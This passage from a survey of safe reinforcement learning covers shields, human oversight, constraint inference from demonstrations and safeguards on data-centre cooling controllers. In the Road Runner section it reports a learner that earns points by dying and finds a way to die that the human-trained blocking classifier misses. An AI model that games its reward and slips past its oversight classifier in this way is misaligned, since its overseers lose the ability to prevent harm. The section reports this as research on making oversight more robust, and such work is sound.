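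| Limit on added risk at each step | 100% | 24% |
| Built from a log | 66% | 20% |
| Built during use | 54% | 16% |
| Built from a log, ignoring earlier steps | 24% | 5% |

The per-step limit had no effect in this task. In a power-management task with a total limit of 1%, it let the risk reach 48%. It did better on a larger drone map, where it kept the risk at 14% and allowed 92% of actions, compared with 74% for the shield built from a log. So a per-step limit may work well, but the user can't count on it. The constructed shields always met their limits, and even the slowest handled about 700 decisions a second. But they require a complete and correct model, including every probability.

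### When nobody knows the probabilities

In practice, someone has to estimate how slippery the tiles are. Ten trial moves on a tile with a true 10% chance of sliding will include no slides about 35% of the time. A shield that estimated a zero chance of sliding from those trials would treat the tile as perfectly safe.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use a range for each probability and plan for the worst values in those ranges. They calculate the ranges with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to get a confidence interval from a count. Ten trials without a slide give a 95% interval from 0 to 31%. Ten slides in 100 trials give 4.9% to 17.6%, and 1,000 in 10,000 give 9.4% to 10.6%.

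If the same interval applies to every tile, the shield's calculation for a sideways step in the top row changes as follows:

| Data for each tile | Slide probability assumed | Risk of the sideways step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials | 17.6% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 trials | 10.6% | 0.28% |
| True value known | 10% | 0.23% |

With a limit of 1%, the robot is allowed to walk along the top row after 10,000 trials but not after 100. Real problems need wider intervals because all the intervals have to be correct at once. To be 95% confident that the intervals for 1,000 probabilities are all correct, we need 99.995% confidence in each one.

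The method also limits total risk by giving the robot a budget that carries over from step to step. Before each move, the learner assigns a budget to every state the move might lead to. The shield requires each budget to cover at least the lowest achievable risk in that state. It also requires that the average of the new budgets, calculated with the worst probabilities in the ranges, not exceed the current budget.

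For simplicity, take the true slide probability of 10% and a robot in the top row with a budget of 1%. For a step east, it has to reserve at least 1.22% in case it slides into the middle row. That leaves b for the top row, where

0.1 × 1.22% + 0.9 × b = 1%

so b is 0.976%. The next step reduces it to 0.949%, and the reductions get larger. After 15 sideways steps, the budget is too small for another one and the robot has to go north. If it slides at any point, it must leave the slope at once. The total risk of this plan is 0.99%. Under the 1% per-step shield, the robot could have gone on walking sideways forever.

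Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the shield stays within the total limit and that the robot always has a permitted action. The proof assumes that the true probabilities lie within the ranges and the limit is achievable at the start even with the worst values. The guarantee for a real environment therefore has the same confidence as the data, for instance 95%.

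They also prove that the shield excludes no safe policy if the program calculates the lowest risks exactly and the simplified safety model doesn't merge situations that a policy needs to tell apart. This is consistent with the result about the ridge because the two shields have different information. Here the learner must divide its risk budget between left and right before it slides. A policy that is reckless only on the left assigns 100% to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 50%, and the shield can then enforce that division whichever way the learner slides.

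Data can't prove that an outcome is impossible. Even if a tile has never thrown the robot two rows south, it might still do so. The method therefore needs either a list of each action's possible outcomes or a known minimum probability for every possible outcome. With such a minimum, enough trials make it unlikely that the data has missed an outcome.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the required level of safety whenever the program could build one. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave ranges too wide for it to build a shield. Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety target with small and medium samples. With more data, the rewards of agents with robust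 shields approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Each safety figure came from 15 test episodes in each of three runs, which is too few to measure a small accident rate, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests.

All of this data came from a simulator. On a real slope, testing one move 100 times from a single tile in the bottom row would send about ten robots into the lava.

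### Updating the shield during learning

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the separate data-gathering phase. They assume that the possible outcomes of each action are known but their probabilities are not. The learner starts under a shield based on almost no information. As the learner acts, a program counts the outcomes. After every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

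A cautious shield can prevent the learner from collecting the data that would justify relaxing it. Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound, 30%, and blocks the action. If the true risk is 12%, the learner may never collect the data to correct the estimate, because the shield blocks unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound, 10%, and allows the action until new data raise that bound above the limit.

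Brorholt and colleagues use the robust version by default but exempt exploration from it. In 5% of steps, the learner picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. This brings back the danger that random moves posed on the loading dock. When they restricted random moves to permitted actions, the learner tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

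Each experiment was repeated 100 times. In a task where the learner collects rewards close to a gravity well, the final policy of an unshielded learner crashed in 99% of episodes, even though crashes carried a penalty. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield given the true probabilities. However, its average reward was only 8, compared with 20 for the shield with the true probabilities and 30 without a shield. In a simulated aircraft task, the final policy with the robust shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The learner had found a mediocre route early on and visited it often, so its estimates there were precise. The shield then kept the aircraft on that route because less familiar and possibly safer routes still looked worse. Optimistic shields did better on this task.

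The length of the lookahead mattered most in a task that offers two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but can lead to an accident. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, shields let the learner choose the dangerous road, and 40% of its trips ended in an accident. A lookahead of at least 100 steps eliminated the accidents. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps cut crashes from 4% to 1.5%, but it also cut the average reward from 8 to 1.

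No single interval for updating the shield worked best in every task either. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the reward from 58 to 79 in a task with scattered sinkholes. In a task that required a detour around a predator, the same change lowered the reward from 6 to -11 and more than doubled the rate of unsafe episodes. Each update changes which actions are available, so the learner has to adapt to what is in effect a new environment.

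The adaptive method has no theorem guaranteeing safety during training. Its default estimator produces ranges without a statistical guarantee, because the version with a guarantee sometimes needed more data than the learner collected. The shield also checks each state separately, without limiting the total risk.

### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use no model of outcomes. Their learner chooses among options, which are ready-made sequences of actions such as driving to the next junction. Written rules and sensor readings give the probability that each action is safe. If an option takes three actions with safety probabilities of 99%, 95% and 99%, the probability that the whole option is safe is their product, about 93%.

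The number and outcome of the steps vary, so a program learns the average product from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the option towards

safety of this action × [chance that the option ends here + chance that it continues × estimated safety of the rest]

This resembles the update in Q-learning, with safety in place of reward. The shield then multiplies the learner's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With two equally likely options that are 90% and 10% safe, the learner would pick the dangerous one 10% of the time instead of 50%. The shield blocks an option completely only if its estimated safety is zero.

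Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. In one version, the vehicle repeats its previous action 30% of the time, so braking at the last moment may fail. On the larger of the two maps, learning the safety estimates during training reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded learner using the same options, and by 83% compared with one with a self-adjusting penalty. Learning the estimates beforehand kept violations during training close to zero, but requires an earlier round of data collection.

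The method addresses the short lookahead of many shields without building a model. Its theorem shows that the safety values are well defined and that repeated calculation reaches them if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The theorem sets no limit on accidents while the estimates are still wrong. The experiments assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and used options that people had designed in advance.

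## Atari games and simulated robots: constraints learned from people

Someone has to write down what a shield should prevent. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constraints on real machines are often hard to specify mathematically. But people can often recognise a dangerous action that they couldn't define, and a program can learn from their reactions or from recordings of what they do.

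### A person watches, then a classifier

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person oversee learners in three Atari games. Nothing that happens in these games does real harm, so the researchers chose an outcome to treat as a catastrophe in each:

- Pong: the paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen.
- Space Invaders: the player shoots their own defensive barriers.
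- Road Runner: the player loses a life on the first level.

Training had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a researcher watched a new learner play a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. A program recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it.
2. The game paused while a neural network learned from these records to predict which actions the person would block.
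3. This classifier replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The classifier scores each action and blocks those that score above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the classifier blocks few enough actions for the agent to learn the game.

Unlike the driving supervisors, who had to be able to drive, the person here needed no skill at the games. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction, such as moving the paddle back up, can prevent. Overflow of the water tank wouldn't qualify, because the valve can't always close at the last moment.

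Without oversight, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learners still learned to play both games well. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At that rate, a learner would still die about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

The Pong classifier also blocked every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other learners, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. One period of human work can therefore protect many learners. However, a programmer could easily have written the Pong rule by hand, so this result is weak evidence about harms that nobody can define.

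### A learner that was only penalised

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained learners that received penalties for catastrophes but whose actions were no longer blocked after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score any learner had achieved, so the points gained through a catastrophe could never make up for it. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, but they did not stop causing them in any of the three games.

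In Pong, the learner kept returning to the forbidden zone because it forgot the danger. Unlike a table of values, which keeps its entry for a dangerous move until the learner tries that move again, a neural network uses the same weights for every situation. Updates from ordinary play can therefore gradually erase what it has learned about a danger it no longer meets. The learner then enters the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

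The researchers checked this explanation by counting how often a trained learner attempted a catastrophe while the classifier was there to block it. They varied how the learner chose its actions and whether it was still learning.

| How the learner chose actions | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
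| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the attempts at catastrophic actions, whether the learner chose its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one. While learning continued, always taking the most probable action increased the attempts to about one in every 13 games, so random choices were not the main cause. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 30%. The enforcer therefore has to stay on while learning continues.

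### Situations the classifier had not seen

In Road Runner, a learner can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the harder second level. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual ways of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of a learner without oversight, because the learner had found a way to die in a part of the screen that looked unlike the classifier's examples.

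The classifier's examples came from the first hours of a beginner's play. As the learner improves, it reaches situations that those hours didn't include, and the classifier becomes less reliable, just as cloned driving policies do in states their teacher didn't visit. In Road Runner, some deaths also earned points, so when the classifier missed one, training reinforced the behaviour that led to it. A classifier can be accurate on nearly all recorded frames and still fail in the few situations that training steers such a learner towards.

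Some of the failure came from labelling mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to the final 0.0001. They also suggest further periods of human oversight as the learner's behaviour changes.

### How much human time this takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human work with a simple formula:

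human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

The catastrophes came quickly because the learner was a beginner. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid most of them, and attempts had fallen to about one in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with a learner that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

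0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 111 days

without a break, which is 333 working days of eight hours. This is awkward for anyone who wants to combine the two kinds of human help. Starting from demonstrations makes early accidents rarer, but it also makes a classifier of this kind slower to train.

Dangers that appear late in a game also require a lot of human oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take a person at least a year.

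They suggest several ways to reduce the work. A learner could deliberately attempt many catastrophes early on, while the person is there to block them. The person could also take breaks while the learner is in familiar, safe areas, but then the program that calls them back must never miss a new danger. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for training physical robots, uses a second learning program to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, though a person can still take over in an emergency.

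### Human reasons and a learned simulator

Saunders and colleagues also suggested asking people to explain why an action was catastrophic, and letting the learner build a model of its world. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, published in July, combine the two ideas. Their method, DROPJ, teaches a car in a simple racing game to stay off the grass:

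1. A neural network learns from 600 recorded drives to predict the next image from the recent images and the driver's action. The result is a world model, or learned simulator.
2. A person drives in the learned simulator for about five minutes, visiting unsafe states on purpose.
3. The person compares 500 pairs of short clips from these drives. They say whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one they prefer. A program uses the answers to train a reward model.
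4. The car tries out many sequences of actions in the world model, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first few actions and plans again.

The safety answers are the justifications, and they count for more than other preferences. Let D be the total predicted reward of clip A minus that of clip B. The reward model gives A a probability of being the better clip of

1 / (1 + e^(−D))

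and training moves this probability towards a target. If both clips are safe and the person prefers A, the target is 0.75, which the model reaches when D is about 1.1. If only A is safe, the target is 1. No finite D reaches it, so training keeps increasing the difference. The reward model therefore learns to give staying off the grass more weight than driving fast.

The 500 comparisons took about 66 minutes. The car never drove onto the grass during training because it trained entirely in the learned simulator, while an ordinary reinforcement learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. In ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without justifications. It also earned less reward, partly because it slowed down for bends. A car trained on a second person's answers to the same questions stayed off the grass in all ten drives.

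The 66 minutes don't include the 600 recorded drives, which would add five hours if each took about 30 seconds, as the simulated ones did. Some recordings must also show unsafe driving, or the world model can't predict what it looks like. For dangers such as a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose recording states near the edge and treating them as unsafe.

The method still worked when 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips were answered wrongly, but it failed when more than 15% of the comparisons that included an unsafe clip were. No separate mechanism enforces the constraint, which is part of a learned reward, so an error in the reward model or the world model can put the car on the grass.

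### Inferring a constraint from recordings

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse constrained reinforcement learning as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they follow. Nobody has to watch the learner or answer questions about it. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from demonstrations. The newer method assumes the reward is already available and infers the constraints, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

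On the loading dock, for example, each move subtracts one point from the reward. Suppose a driver delivers a parcel in 14 moves when a single shorter route would take 10. The detour lowers the reward by four points, so if the driver wants the highest reward, something on the shorter route must be forbidden.

The recording doesn't show what it is. If the short route crosses nine squares that the driver avoided, at least one of them must be off limits, and

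2⁹ − 1 = 511

different sets of forbidden squares would explain the detour. A second recording in which the driver crosses five of the nine would leave 2⁴ − 1 = 15 sets. Neither recording says anything about squares that no better route would have used. The recordings also fit a rule that forbids everything the driver didn't do, but this rule would leave the learner with nothing except copying.

Researchers usually look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the recordings likely. In the usual program, a learner finds the most rewarding policy that the current constraints allow. The program then adjusts the constraints to penalise the teacher's behaviour lightly and the learner's different behaviour heavily, and the two steps repeat. Because several sets of constraints may fit the recordings, VICRL, a method by Liu, Luo and colleagues, keeps a probability distribution over possible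 constraints instead of a single estimate.

To make up for what successful demonstrations leave out, *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) also requires the learner to satisfy a written specification.

### Forty human recordings for each task

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (February 2026), Papadopoulos and Vouros still assume that the reward is known but don't try to identify the constraints. They object to methods that judge a whole run by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. A run with 99 certainly safe steps and one step rated 10% likely to be safe scores 10%, even if the learner recovers immediately.

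Their algorithm, SafeQIL, scores each step separately. A classifier estimates the probability p that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner receives

p × task reward + (1 − p) × ln p

For a task reward of 1, a familiar state with p = 0.9 gives 0.89 and an unfamiliar one with p = 0.1 gives −1.97. A learner that has strayed can therefore gain by returning to familiar states. The algorithm also lowers its value estimate in an unfamiliar state if that estimate exceeds the one for the closest recorded state.

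The researchers used a keyboard to record 40 human runs for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. They compared SafeQIL with these methods:

- ICRL infers a single estimate of the constraint. They tested it with two groups of settings.
- VICRL infers a distribution over constraints.
- SAC-GAIL only imitates, using a classifier's judgement of how closely the learner resembles the teacher as its reward.
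- SAC is an ordinary reinforcement learner with no demonstrations or constraints.

The table gives the average reward and then the average safety cost per test episode. A lower cost is better.

| Method | Reach a goal | Stay inside a boundary | Press buttons | Push an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |
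| VICRL | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| ICRL, first settings | 23.2 / 63 | 28.4 / 178 | 0.3 / 222 | 0.0 / 203 |
| ICRL, second settings | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 45 | 11.9 / 34 | 0.1 / 98 | 0.8 / 88 |
| SAC | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92% compared with SAC. The human demonstrators had no safety cost in any task, and none of the learners matched that. SafeQIL's cost was above 25 in all four tasks, a limit that Wagner and colleagues already criticise as too permissive. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL in three tasks, but its reward collapsed in the two that involve handling objects. SafeQIL's rewards were also negative in those two tasks, so it lowered the cost without learning to do them.

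These costs are for the finished policies. During training, SafeQIL explores for a million steps, and nothing blocks its dangerous actions. Each result also comes from only three training runs, which could differ widely. In the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was larger than the average cost.

More recordings didn't reliably help. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 recordings, and most of the methods generally got worse. In the pushing task, SafeQIL's cost went from 57 with 40 recordings to 100 with 160 and 77 with 320. There were exceptions. In the goal task with 160 recordings, SafeQIL doubled its reward at the same average cost, though its cost varied more between training runs. The researchers suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed over several days of recording, so the recordings showed conflicting actions in similar situations,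 but they didn't test this separately.

### Better routes that the teacher did not take

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu point out that methods that infer constraints through exploration may violate them during training. Their method needs only safe demonstrations. A program learns a dynamics model from the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If a changed version would have earned more reward than the original, the program treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

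The argument is the same as for the driver's detour, and Zhang and colleagues prove it for an ideal case in which the teacher's run is the best one the constraints allow and the model is exact. Any alternative that earns more reward must then break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the teacher's run would not have been the best. The comparison includes the reward still available afterwards, because otherwise a short-term gain that led into a dead end would look like evidence of a constraint.

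On five simulated robot tasks, this method reduced violations by between 35% and 97% compared with an earlier one that also learned from recordings that may be unsafe. A four-legged robot, for example, averaged 2.8 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, down from 87.5 with the earlier method. In four mazes, the inferred forbidden area overlapped the true one by an average of 71%, compared with 43% for the earlier method.

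If people already know the form of the constraint, a single recording may be enough to learn it. Zhang and colleagues tested robots that had to stay on one side of an invisible wall at position −3. A related method of theirs estimated the wall's position as −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. The second estimate would keep the robot almost one unit further from the wall than necessary.

The reasoning relies heavily on the teacher getting as much reward as the constraints allow. A person who takes a longer route out of habit would give the program evidence of a constraint that doesn't exist. The model is also least accurate in situations unlike those in the recordings, which is where the program looks for alternatives.

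### Planning for the worst reward

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more cautious way to use demonstrations. Its method considers every reward function under which the teacher scores within a tolerance ε of the best possible score, rather than choosing the one that most likely explains the teacher's behaviour. It then chooses the policy whose lowest score under any of those functions is highest.

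In their example, a teacher takes the top route of two. There are two possible reward functions:

| Route | Score under the first function | Score under the second function | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, which the teacher took | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With ε = 25, both functions are consistent with the teacher's choice because the top route scores at most 20 points below the best one. The method chooses the bottom route, which guarantees 90 points, whereas a learner that copied the teacher might get only 70.

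Huang and colleagues tested this on a grid with different types of terrain. The learner was given the teacher's policy for a small grid with four types, then had to cross a larger grid that also had a fifth. The demonstration did not rule out a very low reward for the new terrain, so the learner avoided it completely. It otherwise preferred the same terrain as the teacher.

This caution can restrict the learner unnecessarily when the unfamiliar thing is harmless. In a second experiment, the learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block on one side of the track and a yellow block on the other. One teacher had shown that the blue block should be avoided but had never encountered the yellow one. The learner stayed in a narrow strip between the two blocks. After the researchers added a second teacher, who had passed the yellow block without trouble, the learner used that side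 of the track as well.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that people listed in advance, such as the type of terrain. It can avoid unfamiliar terrain only if one of those features distinguishes that terrain from the familiar kinds. If the list had described the fifth terrain the same way as one of the other four, the learner would have treated it as safe.

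## Data-centre cooling: operators' limits on a learning controller

In industrial plants, people who know the equipment can often write down its limits, and an ordinary controller has usually been running it for years. Data-centre cooling has both advantages. Mistakes are expensive because overheated servers slow down or suffer damage. The possible savings are also large, because cooling takes about 30% to 40% of the energy used in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

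In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that only gave advice on cooling. Staff reviewed each recommendation and carried it out by hand, but found this took too much effort. By August 2018, a new version was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres under staff supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works.

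### A decision every five minutes

Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in the cloud predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. Among the combinations that satisfy the safety constraints, the system picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre. The local control system there checks the actions again before carrying them out.

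Google published few technical details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be ordinary predictive control. A later system with a similar core algorithm is much better documented, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested it with Trane, a building-management company, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the system ran a chiller plant, which cools the water that carries heat out of the buildings.

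- It received 50 readings, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines were on. The engineers chose these from 176.
- It had 12 settings to choose, including the target temperature of each chiller, the water flow and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use.
- Its reward was the energy used in each five-minute step, with a minus sign.

Most of the settings are setpoints, which are targets that the plant's ordinary equipment controllers try to reach. For each decision, the program generates about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and predicts the results of each over the next 15 minutes. It retrains its networks every day on all the data collected so far.

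### Limits on commands and limits on results

Luo and colleagues gave the learner 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the resulting readings. A constraint on commands might cap a chiller's temperature setpoint. The program can check each command before sending it, so it can guarantee that the learner never breaks this kind of constraint.

A constraint on a reading might say that the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). The readings depend partly on the weather and on how many people are in the building, so the program has to predict them. It uses ten neural networks, which start from different random weights, and accepts an action only if

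average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the networks predict a peak of 44.5°F on average. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the sum of the two is 44.8°F and the program allows the action. A standard deviation of 0.8°F raises the sum to 45.3°F, and the program discards the action.

The learner explores in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, by picking at random from the actions that have passed both checks. It favours actions that might save a lot of energy but whose results are uncertain. The robot on the loading dock could pick a fatal move at random, but here a random choice can break a limit only if the predictions are wrong.

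The networks' predictions can be wrong without warning, since all ten were trained on the same data and may make the same mistake. This check has no proved model of the plant, unlike a shield with a formal guarantee. Luo and colleagues designed it to keep readings within their limits if the predictions are correct, and the plant's managers tolerated small violations.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for Google's data centres. The table separates the two checks that they count as one safeguard.

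| Safeguard | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | Removes actions that the learner has little confidence in | The learner's own model |
| Check in the cloud | Compares the chosen action with the operators' list of constraints | Written rules, plus predictions where a rule concerns future temperatures |
| Check on site | Compares the command with the local system's own constraints | Written rules, outside the learner |
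| Continuous monitoring | Looks for broken constraints | Written rules and sensors |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a violation | Written rules |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes when control passes over | The control system |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud and the plant in contact | The network connection |
| Backup controller | Runs the plant when the AI is off | The rules used before the AI |
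| Human override | Replaces any AI action | The operators |

The on-site check is an enforcer in the strict sense. It still works if the learner's model is wrong or the software in the cloud has a fault. In Luo and colleagues' plants, the local system could also change an unsafe command before passing it to the equipment.

### Returning control to the ordinary controller

Trane's ordinary controller follows a fixed program called the Sequence of Operations, which determines when each machine turns on and what its setpoints are. It runs the plant by default, and the learner's recommendations take effect only after an operator flips a switch. Control goes back to the ordinary controller in three cases:

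- The learner has broken a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.
- It has produced no action, because of a software fault or because the constraints contradict each other.
- Staff at Trane or on the research team are uncomfortable with its recommendations and switch it off.

The trigger in the data-centre system acts only after a violation, whereas the cautious policy in SOOPER, the race-car method, takes over before the predicted harm exceeds the budget. Acting after a violation is acceptable for a plant whose managers allow small violations, but it would be useless for a helicopter near the ground.

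Newer data centres leave less time to react. Phaidra (2026), which Jim Gao co-founded after leading DeepMind's energy team, sells learning controllers for liquid-cooled AI servers. Thousands of chips in these data centres can go from idle to full power within seconds, but a conventional controller responds only once the coolant warms up, three to five minutes later. Phaidra's controller uses the servers' power draw as an early warning and responds in under 10 seconds. Phaidra reports that in live comparisons at NVIDIA and CoreWeave, temperature overshoots were 75% to 80% smaller than with a well-tuned conventional controller. Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* describes much the same safety layers around the learner as Google's, with limits for the whole plant and for each machine, a check for lost connections and a manual kill switch.

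### What the old controller's records left out

The records of an existing controller can be poor training data, even when that controller has run a plant safely for years. Luo and colleagues had almost a year of records, but the fixed program had kept many settings the same throughout. Their networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's needs without using the settings. The predictions were accurate on the records but were useless for choosing an action, since every action appeared to have the same effect.

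An ordinary accuracy test didn't reveal this. The engineers built a few dozen tests of cause and effect, such as how predicted energy use changes when one chiller runs instead of two, and compared the predictions with what cooling experts expected. They then removed inputs that let the networks ignore the settings. Even so, the networks did not learn how much energy the condenser pumps used until the engineers dropped the old controller's records and trained only on data collected while the learner was in control. The old records were about ten times as large as the data that remained.

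Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, measured a similar effect in 2018 on a Google server floor. Their program adjusted the fans and water valves of many dozens of air-cooling units every 30 seconds, using a model of how temperatures and air pressures respond. They trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each version control the floor for about a day:

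| Training data | Cost of power and water when close to target |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration within safe ranges | 110 |
| A week of the existing controllers' records | 118 |
| 3 hours of the program's own best guesses | 140 |

The week of records produced a worse controller than the exploration did, even though it was 56 times as long. The existing controllers keep conditions so steady that a model trained on their records may learn to predict no change. Acting on best guesses gave the worst result, although the water entering the units was also somewhat warmer that day. Abbeel and Ng's helicopters needed no random exploration, but their pilots had already recorded varied flying.

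Lazic and colleagues still used the old records for safety, to set the range within which each fan and valve could vary during exploration. They also limited how far a setting could change in one step. Within these limits, the controller learned cause and effect from its own trials. Where no such records exist, the researchers suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes another remedy. Meta trains its learner in a simulator, using historical data supplemented with conditions that its data centres have not yet experienced. It chose this approach because a policy that learns online could overheat the servers.

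Zhan and colleagues trained a policy on the ordinary controllers' records alone, using 20 months of data from one server room and 15 from another in a commercial data centre in China. Training rewards actions with a high estimated value but subtracts a penalty for the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Their model also includes knowledge that the records lack, such as which cooling units affect which sensors. Its predictions were much less accurate without this knowledge.

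Their temperature limit is part of the reward. For a cold-aisle sensor reading T, with a limit of 25°C, the penalty before weighting is

ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

This penalty is about 0.01 at 20°C, 0.7 at the limit and 2.1 at 27°C. The learner could therefore accept a breach in exchange for enough saved energy, and its commands went straight to the cooling units. It never broke a limit in more than 2,000 hours of testing, but that doesn't guarantee it never will. In a small test room, conservative Q-learning, which also learns from records, did poorly at keeping the temperature below the limit.

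A cooling controller can also use both demonstrations and an enforcer. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first imitated existing control and then had a program correct its unsafe actions. The system broke temperature limits far less often than a learner trained with penalties, and still saved substantial power.

### How much energy the learners saved

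| System | Comparison | Length of test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao, Google data centres | The same sites before AI control | Nine months | 12% at first, about 30% later |
| Luo and colleagues, university campus | Ordinary controller on alternate days | Three months | 9% |
| Luo and colleagues, mixed-use building | Ordinary controller on alternate days | Three months | 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues, two server rooms | Ordinary controllers at similar server loads | Several periods, from hours to days | 14% to 21% |

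Luo and colleagues' test is the most convincing. They switched controllers every day, so both faced similar weather and demand. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger when compared with a typical plant. The learner improved during the test, but the engineers were fixing its software at the same time, and cooler autumn weather may have helped.

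Google's 30% figure is less certain because it compares the system with past performance, so other changes at the data centres could have contributed. Zhan and colleagues' highest figures, 20% and 21%, compare runs in October and November with ordinary control in May. Their percentages also cover only the air-cooling units. In one room, these units' energy use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' consumption to 3.4%, a saving of about 1% of the servers' consumption.

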